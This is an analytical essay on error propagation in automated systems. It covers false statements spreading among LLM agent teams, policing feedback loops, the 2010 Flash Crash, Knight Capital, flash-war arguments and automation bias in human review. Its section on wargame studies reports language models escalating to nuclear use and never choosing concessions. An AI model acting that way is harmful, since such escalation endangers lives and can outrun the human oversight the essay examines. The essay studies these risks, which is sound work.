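Agents that work in a team put one another's messages into their context, so one agent's false statement can become another's premise. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this process much as epidemiologists describe an infection. They follow one false statement, for example that a program needs a certain version of a software library. An agent has *adopted* the statement if its output asserts it or depends on it, but not if the output mentions it only to reject it. The team has reached a *false consensus* when average adoption rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds.

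Their model needs four quantities:

- *sᵢ* is the probability that agent i has adopted the statement.
- *β*, the transmission probability, is the chance that a message from one adopter makes a reader adopt the statement in that round.
- *δ*, the recovery rate, is the chance that an adopter drops the statement in that round.
- *A* is a table of who reads whom, in which aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j, and 0 if it doesn't.

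An agent avoids adoption in a given round only if every message fails to persuade it. If the messages act independently, the probability of that is the product of (1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ) over all agents j. This gives

next sᵢ = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − product of (1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ)].

The first part covers adopters that keep the statement, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. While adoption is still rare, every s is small, and the products of small numbers are small enough to ignore. What remains is

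next s ≈ (1 − δ)s + βAs,

where s now stands for the whole list of probabilities. Multiplying such a list by A again and again eventually stretches it by a fixed factor each time. That factor is the *spectral radius* of A, written ρ(A), the size of its largest eigenvalue. If every agent reads d others, ρ(A) is simply d. Adoption therefore changes by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, and it grows if

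βρ(A) > δ.

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to the spread they observed in teams of language models, and found β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for teams whose agents talk directly to one another. If five agents all read one another, ρ(A) is 4 and βρ(A) is 1.48, about 59 times the recovery rate δ. If one of the five starts with the false statement, average adoption starts at 20%, and the full equation gives 49% after one round, 78% after two and 92% after three. Cutting connections would slow the spread but not stop it. Even in a ring, where each agent reads only one neighbour, ρ(A) would be 1 and βρ(A) would be 0.37, still far above δ.

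By the third round, each agent reads answers from four other agents that nearly all agree, but they are repeating a single statement, much as the targeting software counted one informant's report three times. The agreement can also make correction harder, because an agent that corrects itself will read the false statement again in the next round.

The condition fails for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the previous agent's output. No message can return to its sender, so ρ(A) is zero, which is never greater than the recovery rate. Yet errors pass down chains very well. For chains, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, and average adoption ended at 92%. In a single pass through five agents, an error made by the first reaches the last with probability 0.92⁴, or 72%.

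The spectral radius measures whether an error can multiply by circulating, not how many agents it reaches. In a chain, once the first agent drops the error, the later agents stop receiving it and can gradually recover. But at a recovery rate of 0.005, the first agent takes 200 rounds on average to drop the error, and few teams work for that long.

The fitted values of β also vary with the arrangement, from 0.37 among agents that all talk to one another to 0.92 in a chain, perhaps because an agent with only one source has less reason to doubt it. An engineer therefore couldn't measure β once for a language model and use that value for any team. The equation fits the observed curves closely, but Xie and colleagues chose β and δ to match those curves, so the fit doesn't show that the equation could predict how an error spreads through a new team.

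### Predicting the spread from single agents

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) attempt that kind of prediction in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They run a team of agents twice on the same question, once with an error planted in the input, and compare what each agent receives and produces in the two runs. From this they estimate how strongly each agent passes on each of four kinds of error, such as false facts and irrelevant material.

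A team of agents can amplify an error even when each agent weakens it. Suppose there is only one kind of error, and two agents read a faulty report and pass their results to a third, which adds them up. If each agent's output changes by 0.6 for every unit of change in its input, a one-unit error in the report changes the final output by 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.72, so the error shrinks. If the figure is 0.8, the final change is 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 1.28, so the error grows, because it reaches the third agent by two paths.

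Yu and colleagues treat each agent's turn as a separate point in the network, so the network has no loops and they can add up all the paths from the planted error to the final answer. The method works for both chains and discussions. On new questions, the predicted and measured strength of the spread had a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that went straight from the planted error to the final answer. The exact size of the change was harder to predict, and the method's average error was only slightly lower (0.22 to 0.24, against 0.25 to 0.26). The method is therefore better at identifying which of two teams is more fragile than at measuring how fragile a team is. All the teams used Qwen models, so other models may behave differently.

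In the same experiments, false information did much more damage when every agent received it than when only one did. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, when all the agents received the same false information, as would happen if they all consulted one outdated database. The drop was about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. In one team whose agents all talked to one another, a shared error lowered accuracy from 38% to 8%.

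An error at one agent had little effect in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, whereas Xie and colleagues saw single statements spread through whole teams. One reason is that Xie and colleagues counted agents that adopted a particular statement, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, and a false statement can spread without changing the answer. Probably the more important difference is that the other agents in the experiments by Yu and colleagues still had the correct version of the question and its documents, so they could check the false message against them.

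### When errors shrink

Passing work from one model to another can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models take turns writing about topics such as DNA and the Roman Empire, with each model reading the earlier answers first. They split the answers into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that the evidence supported less. In chains of three models, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Of the individual claims the researchers followed from one answer to the next, models corrected or weakened 54.6% and amplified only 7.3%.

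Some of the improvement came from saying less. Another 15.2% of claims either disappeared or were true ones that a later model distorted or needlessly removed, and agreement with reference facts fell from 0.789 to 0.769. A single model that looked up documents had a worse score for unsupported claims (0.333) but agreed with the reference facts more often (0.798). It may be the better choice if the aim is to give a doctor or an analyst correct facts.

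The size of the fall may also overstate the effect of correction, because the published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA's average over the whole main experiment matches the average for the third position to six decimal places. LLaMA may make fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3 whether or not it has earlier answers to correct. Rotating the order would separate this explanation from correction. The results for individual claims suggest that correction did take place, but they don't show how much of the fall it caused.

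### Does the structure of a team amplify errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving each the same computing budget. In an *independent* team, agents work separately and a program joins their results without comparing them. In a *decentralised* team, agents debate with one another. In a *centralised* team, a coordinator hands out the work and checks what comes back. In a *hybrid* team, there is a coordinator, but agents also send some messages directly to one another. The table shows each arrangement's "trace-level error amplification" and its average success on two of the tasks.

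| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Success in financial analysis | Success in planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 35% | 57% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 55% | 17% |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 61% | 33% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 60% | 35% |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 63% | 28% |

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) includes a theorem that limits how much more often a team of independent agents can fail than a single agent. If n agents each do one part of a job, each fails with probability p, and any failed part ruins the result, the team's failure rate is at most n times p. Four agents that each fail 5% of the time will spoil 18.5% of jobs, or 3.7 times as many as one agent with a single part. A coordinator that catches three errors in four lowers this to 4.9%. The teams in the experiments had at most four agents, so under these assumptions they could have failed at most four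 times as often as a single agent, not 17 times.

The figure of 17.2 measures trace-level amplification, which is the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, as estimated from records of the runs. When Kim and colleagues compared how often teams and single agents failed at their tasks, the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3. In financial analysis, the independent team failed less often than the single agent, despite its figure of 17.2. After the researchers controlled for other differences between the teams, trace-level amplification did not predict success.

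How well the work divides up seems to matter more. In financial analysis, one agent can study a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. In the planning task, agents made objects in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although neither job needed its own agent, and the team used much of its budget on messages. The independent team did worst at planning, but its agents never read one another's work, so errors spreading between them cannot be the reason.

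## When automated decisions change the data or set off one another

Agents in a team pass errors to one another in messages, but errors also spread through the outside world, because an automated action can change what the same system or another one observes next. In a *feedback loop*, a system's outputs affect its later inputs. Police software that sends patrols to one district will receive more crime records from that district, and may then send even more patrols there. A loop can also run through several systems, as when one trading program's sale lowers a price, which causes other programs to sell.

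### Patrols that follow their own records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the policing loop with an urn of coloured balls. A town has two districts, A and B, and one police officer. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Nobody records crime in the other district that day.

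Suppose the two districts have equal crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. To keep the example short, suppose also that the officer finds a crime on every visit. The first days might go like this:

| Day | Red balls (A) | Black balls (B) | Chance of a patrol in A | The officer goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | A |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% | B |
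| 5 | 4 | 2 | 67% | A |

By the fifth morning, A has twice as much recorded crime as B, purely by chance. Further patrols don't correct this. The next ball will raise A's share to 71% with probability two thirds or lower it to 57% with probability one third, so its expected value stays at 67%. Each new ball also changes the share less than the one before, so the split gradually settles at an arbitrary value. When the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final split is equally likely, and there is a 40% chance that one district ends up with more than 80% of the patrols. If the urn instead starts with 60 red and 40 black balls from past policing, A's share will usually settle between 50% and 70%, and the officer will never learn that the districts are alike.

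With equal crime, then, the split of patrols drifts, but neither area ends up with all of them. Even a slight difference in crime changes that. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime. But the proof allows unlimited time. If the records start out large and evenly split, A's count of recorded crimes would have to grow more than three-billion-fold before B's share of patrols reached 90%.

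Discarding old data makes the problem much more urgent. Suppose the urn keeps only the ten latest crimes. Sooner or later all ten will come from one district by chance, even if both districts have equal crime, and the officer will never visit the other district again. Real programs also rely more on recent data. Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial program for directing patrols, and trained it on data from the previous 180 days.

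Their correction discards some of the crime records, and a larger share of them where patrols are more frequent. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on a tenth of the days in each. That produces 90 records from A and 10 from B. The program then keeps each record from A with a probability of 10%, which is B's share of the patrols, and each record from B with a probability of 90%, which is A's share. About nine remain from each district. Dividing each district's original count by its share of patrols also gives equal figures, without discarding any records. Both methods need some patrols in each district, and neither helps if officers overlook more crime in one than in the other.

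Ensign and colleagues summarise a 2016 simulation of Oakland, California, in which Lum and Isaac showed the loop. They gave PredPol the city's records of drug crime and compared its predictions with an estimate of drug use based on health surveys. The program kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated rates of drug use.

Ensign and colleagues then applied their urn model to two Oakland districts. Based on estimated drug use, one district should have received 57% of the patrols, but the model eventually sent all of them there. By their formula, giving residents' reports the same weight as officers' discoveries lowered that share to about 60%. That is a large improvement, but it assumes that people in both districts report crime equally often.

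Evidence from real patrols is more reassuring but fairly limited. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between days when officers followed the program's maps and days when they followed human analysts' maps. Two of the three had co-founded PredPol. The trial also concerned burglary and car theft. Victims usually report these crimes, whereas police discover most drug crime themselves, so the trial tested the feedback loop where it should be weak. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020.

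### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the urn model, the crime records were wrong, but patrols did not change the amount of crime. Some forecasts change the outcome they predict, which researchers call *performative prediction*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of drivers filling a route with traffic because a forecast said it was the fastest.

Suppose a road takes 20 minutes when empty and one minute more for every 100 cars. An app forecasts 20 minutes, 1,000 drivers choose the road, and the trip takes 30. The next day the app forecasts 30, only 500 drivers choose the road, and the trip takes 25. A forecast of 25 then attracts 750 drivers, and the trip takes 27.5. The corrections keep shrinking until the app forecasts about 26 minutes 40 seconds, which attracts 667 drivers and proves correct. A forecast that remains right after people act on it has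 *performative stability*, a term that *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) traces to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Repeated updating doesn't always produce a stable forecast. If each extra minute in the forecast deterred 150 drivers instead of 50, every correction would overshoot by more than the last.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate predictions are always achievable in a certain formal sense, even about people who react to the forecast, but that they are often undesirable. For example, a school could predict that a pupil will fail, give its tutors to other pupils as a result, and so cause the failure it predicted.

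### An accurate model that harms patients

Medicine has the same problem when doctors use a prediction to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it treats only those with the best predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours also respond better to it, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients who would benefit more.

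A made-up example shows why the hospital might not notice. Suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones, and radiotherapy helps only the patients with fast tumours. The table includes the AUC, a common measure of how well a model separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor has a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

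| Policy | Six-month survivors, slow tumours | Six-month survivors, fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Because of the low score, one patient with a fast-growing tumour has a 20% chance of living six months instead of 40%. If the patient dies, the prediction looks correct. The new policy causes 20 more deaths within six months, while the model's AUC rises.

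The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 20% survived, so a check of *calibration*, which compares predicted percentages with actual ones, would raise an alarm. The hospital might respond by retraining the model on the new data. The model would then correctly predict 20%, and its forecast would be stable, but it would still harm these patients by denying them the treatment.

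Good models can fail the same checks. Suppose a model identifies patients with a 30% risk of a heart attack, and doctors give them a drug that lowers their risk to 10%, the same as everyone else's. The model's predictions no longer distinguish who is more likely to have a heart attack, and a hospital that watched only its accuracy might withdraw it even though it had helped patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed any group's outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because the change in treatment had no effect.

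They therefore recommend watching treatments and patients' outcomes. The best test is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers, then compares how their patients fare with how other caregivers' patients fare. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody. Their calculations show that the harm can occur with ordinary treatment effects, but not how often it occurs in real hospitals.

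### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs react to one another in fractions of a second, whereas a hospital may need months to see the effects of its own policy. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, quickly recovered much of the loss and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Staff at the two US market regulators named in the title, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account that September.

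Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous, and buyers were scarce by mid-afternoon, according to *Crash Cart* by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010). At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports that the program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. For a similar sale within the previous year, the company had used settings that also took price and time into account.

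Drawing on the official report, the economics blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) points out that this rule created a feedback loop. The program's sales raised the trading volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. If each contract sold led to five contracts of trading in the next minute, the program's selling would level off at about 1.8 times its original rate. If each led to more than about 11, the selling would keep growing by itself.

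Between 2:41 and 2:44, the E-mini's price fell by about 3%. Traders who profit from gaps between related prices then bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, because they were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth.

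Under the 9% rule, those 27,000 trades alone allowed the fund's program to sell about 2,400 more contracts, 12 times as many as the high-frequency traders had kept. The program in effect treated trading volume as a measure of willing buyers, and the other programs' reselling made that measure less accurate. A five-second halt in futures trading then stopped the E-mini's fall.

No program had to malfunction for this to happen. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of every E-mini transaction on that day and the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. Programs that behave acceptably on ordinary days can therefore do damage together when buyers are scarce, and testing each program separately might not reveal that risk.

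The main dispute about the cause concerns Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US authorities accused of *spoofing* in 2015. Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts. Fake sell orders corrupt the data other traders see by making it look as if many people want to sell. On the day of the crash, Sarao's orders made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders on the E-mini market before they were cancelled, according to Hedgeweek. The original investigators had the complete list of orders but did not look for spoofing, their supervisor told Treasury & Risk (2015).

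Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. The CFTC's *Release Number 7486-16* links the fake orders to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers, which contributed to the crash. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* includes a commentary arguing that Sarao did the same thing on many other days, so his spoofing cannot explain what was different about the day of the crash.

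That objection is good but not decisive, since a practice that does little harm on most days can matter when buyers are already scarce. The timing also weakens the CFTC's case, because Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, a minute before the steepest fall began. The orders may have helped to drive buyers away earlier in the afternoon, but the large sale and the reactions to it explain the fall itself much better.

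### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, software at a single firm, the US broker Knight Capital, caused a similar shock because one of its feedback loops had stopped working. The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Normally it counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the order.

Knight changed the program before 1 August 2012, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers and nobody checked, according to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. The old code had once contained the instruction to stop, but Knight had moved that instruction elsewhere and never retested the old code. When certain customer orders reached the server on the morning of 1 August, they activated the old code, which sent out small orders without registering that it had already filled them.

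According to the SEC's order, Knight's system made over four million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order. The trades involved more than 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

The missing code was the fault, the system's incorrect record of orders as unfilled was the error, and the loss was the failure. A faster computer would have increased the loss because the results of the trades never corrected that record. People could have corrected it, but *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015) reports that Knight ignored dozens of error messages before the unwanted orders began.

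### From a flash crash to a flash war

Automated weapons might set off one another in the same way. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that if several countries automated their defences, one error could start a *flash war*, a spiral of attacks and counterattacks too fast for people to stop. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also compares this danger to the crash of 2010.

The same mechanism applies well here. Each side's system would treat the other's action as evidence of the other side's intentions, even if a fault caused it. The outcome would depend on how strongly each side reacts. Over ten exchanges, attacks would grow to about six times their original size if each response were 20% larger than the attack before it, and shrink to about a tenth if each were 20% smaller. As in the Flash Crash, the escalation could happen without either system breaking its own rules.

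Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Trading programs share one electronic market, where an order takes effect almost at once, while missiles and ships need minutes or days to arrive. Most armed forces also still require a person to approve most attacks. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. While they last, these differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash.

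The remaining differences would make an automated military escalation worse than a market crash. A very low share price attracts buyers, who push the price up again, but the destruction of an air base may persuade its owner to fire the remaining missiles before losing them too. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, whereas no authority can pause both sides of a war. The market also recovered within the day, but deaths would be permanent even if the fighting ended as quickly.

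*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that there are no known accidental wars, and that the threat of mutual destruction gives both sides a strong reason to prevent one. But there have been unintended escalations, and a country that fears losing its ability to strike back has more reason to automate. Almost all of the historical record also comes from crises in which people made the decisions, so it is less reassuring about automated ones. The Flash Crash shows that fast automated systems can form a dangerous loop, but we can't use it to estimate how likely such a loop is between armies.

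### Crises played by language models

Simulations can test whether language models escalate when they face one another. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose their actions at the same time, from options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

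In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. The models sometimes reduced their level of violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. (A game against itself counts as two appearances.) Only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a model that seems restrained in an open-ended test may not stay restrained under a deadline.

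The simulation occasionally replaced a side's chosen action with a more extreme one, much like the fault that might start a flash war. The opponent could not tell that it was an accident. Such accidents happened in 86% of the games. They also caused both of the all-out nuclear wars that GPT-5.2 started, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. Gemini started a third on purpose. But GPT-5.2's two accidents came in the last turn of a game, so no chain of responses followed. The simulation also paused while each player decided what to do, so it could not test the central claim of the flash war argument, that machine speed makes escalation worse.

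Jensen and colleagues asked models for single decisions, with no opponent. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how the question was framed. Eight models answered each version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers. Both of those models are Chinese. Every model chose a nuclear attack less than 2% of the time.

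Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In Payne's games it used nuclear weapons in nine of 14 appearances, or 64%. Part of the gap between the studies comes from counting whole games instead of single answers. A player who chose a nuclear attack on 2% of turns would do so at least once in 28% of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged about that length. The rest may come from the pressure of an opponent who keeps escalating, but the studies also used different scenarios and lists of options. Giving the same model the same crisis with and without a live opponent would separate these explanations.

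The answers in the single-decision test were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An opponent would find it hard to predict a government whose adviser changes its recommendation when asked the same question again. Models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

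Fairly simple changes may reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) tested two that need little expertise and reported promising early results. The test was a 14-day wargame in which each country chose from 27 possible actions each day. The researchers used one small model without safety training because they expected it to escalate often. The same changes might achieve less with a model that already shows restraint until a deadline approaches.

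## Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

A government that asks a language model for advice in a nuclear crisis would still expect a person to reject a bad recommendation. Hospitals, courts and police forces rely on the same safeguard when they use decision support systems. It works only if the reviewer:

- sees evidence that would reveal the error,
- has time to use that evidence,
- is willing to disagree with the machine,
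- has the authority to stop the action, and
- steps in before the action becomes irreversible.

One missing condition is enough to let an error through. For example, the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike had plenty of authority but were in a hurry.

### A thousand items and ten reviewers

Suppose software sends ten reviewers 1,000 items to approve in 24 hours, about the reported number of targets on the first day in Iran. If all ten work the whole time, they have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes per item. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, they can check 720 items, and the other 28% go through unchecked.

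Checking an item doesn't guarantee that the reviewer finds the error. Suppose the reviewers can see the revealing evidence for half of the wrong items they check. They recognise 60% of those errors and are willing to object, and in 90% of those cases they have the authority to stop the action in time. Then

share of errors caught = 0.72 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 19%.

If 50 of the 1,000 items are wrong, the reviewers stop about ten of them and the other 40 go ahead.

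The percentages are invented, but the calculation helps show where extra effort would do the most good. With four more reviewers, the team could check every item and would catch 27% of the errors. If the original ten reviewers instead had the evidence that reveals the error in 90% of cases, rather than half, they would catch 35%.

The calculation also assumes that the unchecked items are a random sample. If the reviewers start with the riskiest items, the 720 they check might include 90% of the errors, and they would catch 24% of all errors. They could also spend 14.4 minutes on every item, which would be better than leaving 28% unchecked as long as they still recognised at least 43% of the errors they had evidence for, down from 60%.

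### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known report of hurried review concerns Lavender, the Israeli database that scores people as possible targets. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *Lavender* (2024), an article in +972 Magazine. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

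According to Abraham's sources, officers mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no female fighters. The sources also said that about 10% of the people Lavender marked were not fighters or had only a loose connection to an armed group. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. Officers would catch the 20 women and miss the 80 men, however carefully they checked each target's sex. More time would help only if they used it to look at other evidence.

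The checks may have been short largely because of policy rather than a lack of time. The officer described handling dozens of targets a day, and checking 60 targets for 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes. Abraham's sources said the army had stopped requiring a closer look after a sample of several hundred names suggested that Lavender was right 90% of the time.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and military directives. That rule could exist and still have had little effect, since the officers were describing what they did in practice. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) mentions the group's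 work documenting Israel's automated tools in Gaza, some of which use AI. But the 20-second figure comes from an anonymous officer, and nobody has published records showing how typical it was.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as may have happened to staff who expected Maven to flag old records. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*) found both kinds among students using a simple flight simulator. When an automated aid failed to mention an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about 65% of the students followed it, although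 the instruments showed it was wrong.

Knowing more about AI does not steadily reduce the bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introduction to AI might therefore make army officers trust it more. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, though, so the experiment can't show how trained officers behave when lives are at stake.

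A trial with doctors suggests that even after fairly thorough training, reviewers still miss many errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, while those with correct advice scored 84.9%. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since the advice contained errors in only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

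People also sometimes follow worthless advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers decide whether to fire at targets in a simulated drone mission. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so the volunteers had no good reason to think its judgment was better than theirs. When it disagreed, they reversed their decisions 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another. The task was deliberately hard and nobody was in danger, so these rates may not apply to real strikes.

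In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants followed advice from an algorithm no more often than identical advice from a human expert. Participants in the last experiment included 1,345 civil servants. They may still have trusted advice too much in general, because people can defer to a human expert's mistakes as well.

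### When advice helps and when people ignore it

Reviewers can also lose accuracy by trusting a machine too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half the doctors use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could consult it missed most of the possible gain.

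The same research group found a clearer benefit in a trial about treatment decisions. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), 92 doctors worked through cases that had no single right answer, such as how to tell a patient about an unexpected finding. Those given GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking for longer.

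Two larger studies looked at real patients. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, followed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. An OpenAI model read the clinicians' notes and interrupted them only when it found a serious problem. Independent doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. At first, clinicians finished more than a third of their visits with a serious alert unresolved. This fell to about a fifth after the clinics had coached staff in using it, so a correct warning alone was not enough. (OpenAI staff helped to write the study.)

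*Nationwide Real-World Implementation of AI for Cancer Detection* (Eisemann et al., 2025) covers breast cancer screening of 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't, and called back slightly fewer women for more tests. The software raised an alert when a radiologist had marked a scan as normal but the software judged it highly suspicious. Those alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't fully correct for.

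*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score in some bail cases and not in others. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Decisions based on the score alone would generally have been worse than the judge's.

These results fit the pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when people were the better judges and worsen them when the AI was. A reviewer who can't tell the machine's good answers from its bad ones will sometimes overrule a good one. The pattern suggests that human review helps less as the machine improves. Results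 varied widely across the experiments, though. The average also measures ordinary accuracy, whereas a reviewer of missile strikes may be there mainly to prevent a few catastrophic mistakes, and might accept many false alarms to do so.

### How reviewers change over time

The less often a machine errs, the harder its errors are to notice. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) showed the effect of rarity in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, where volunteers looked for tools among other objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

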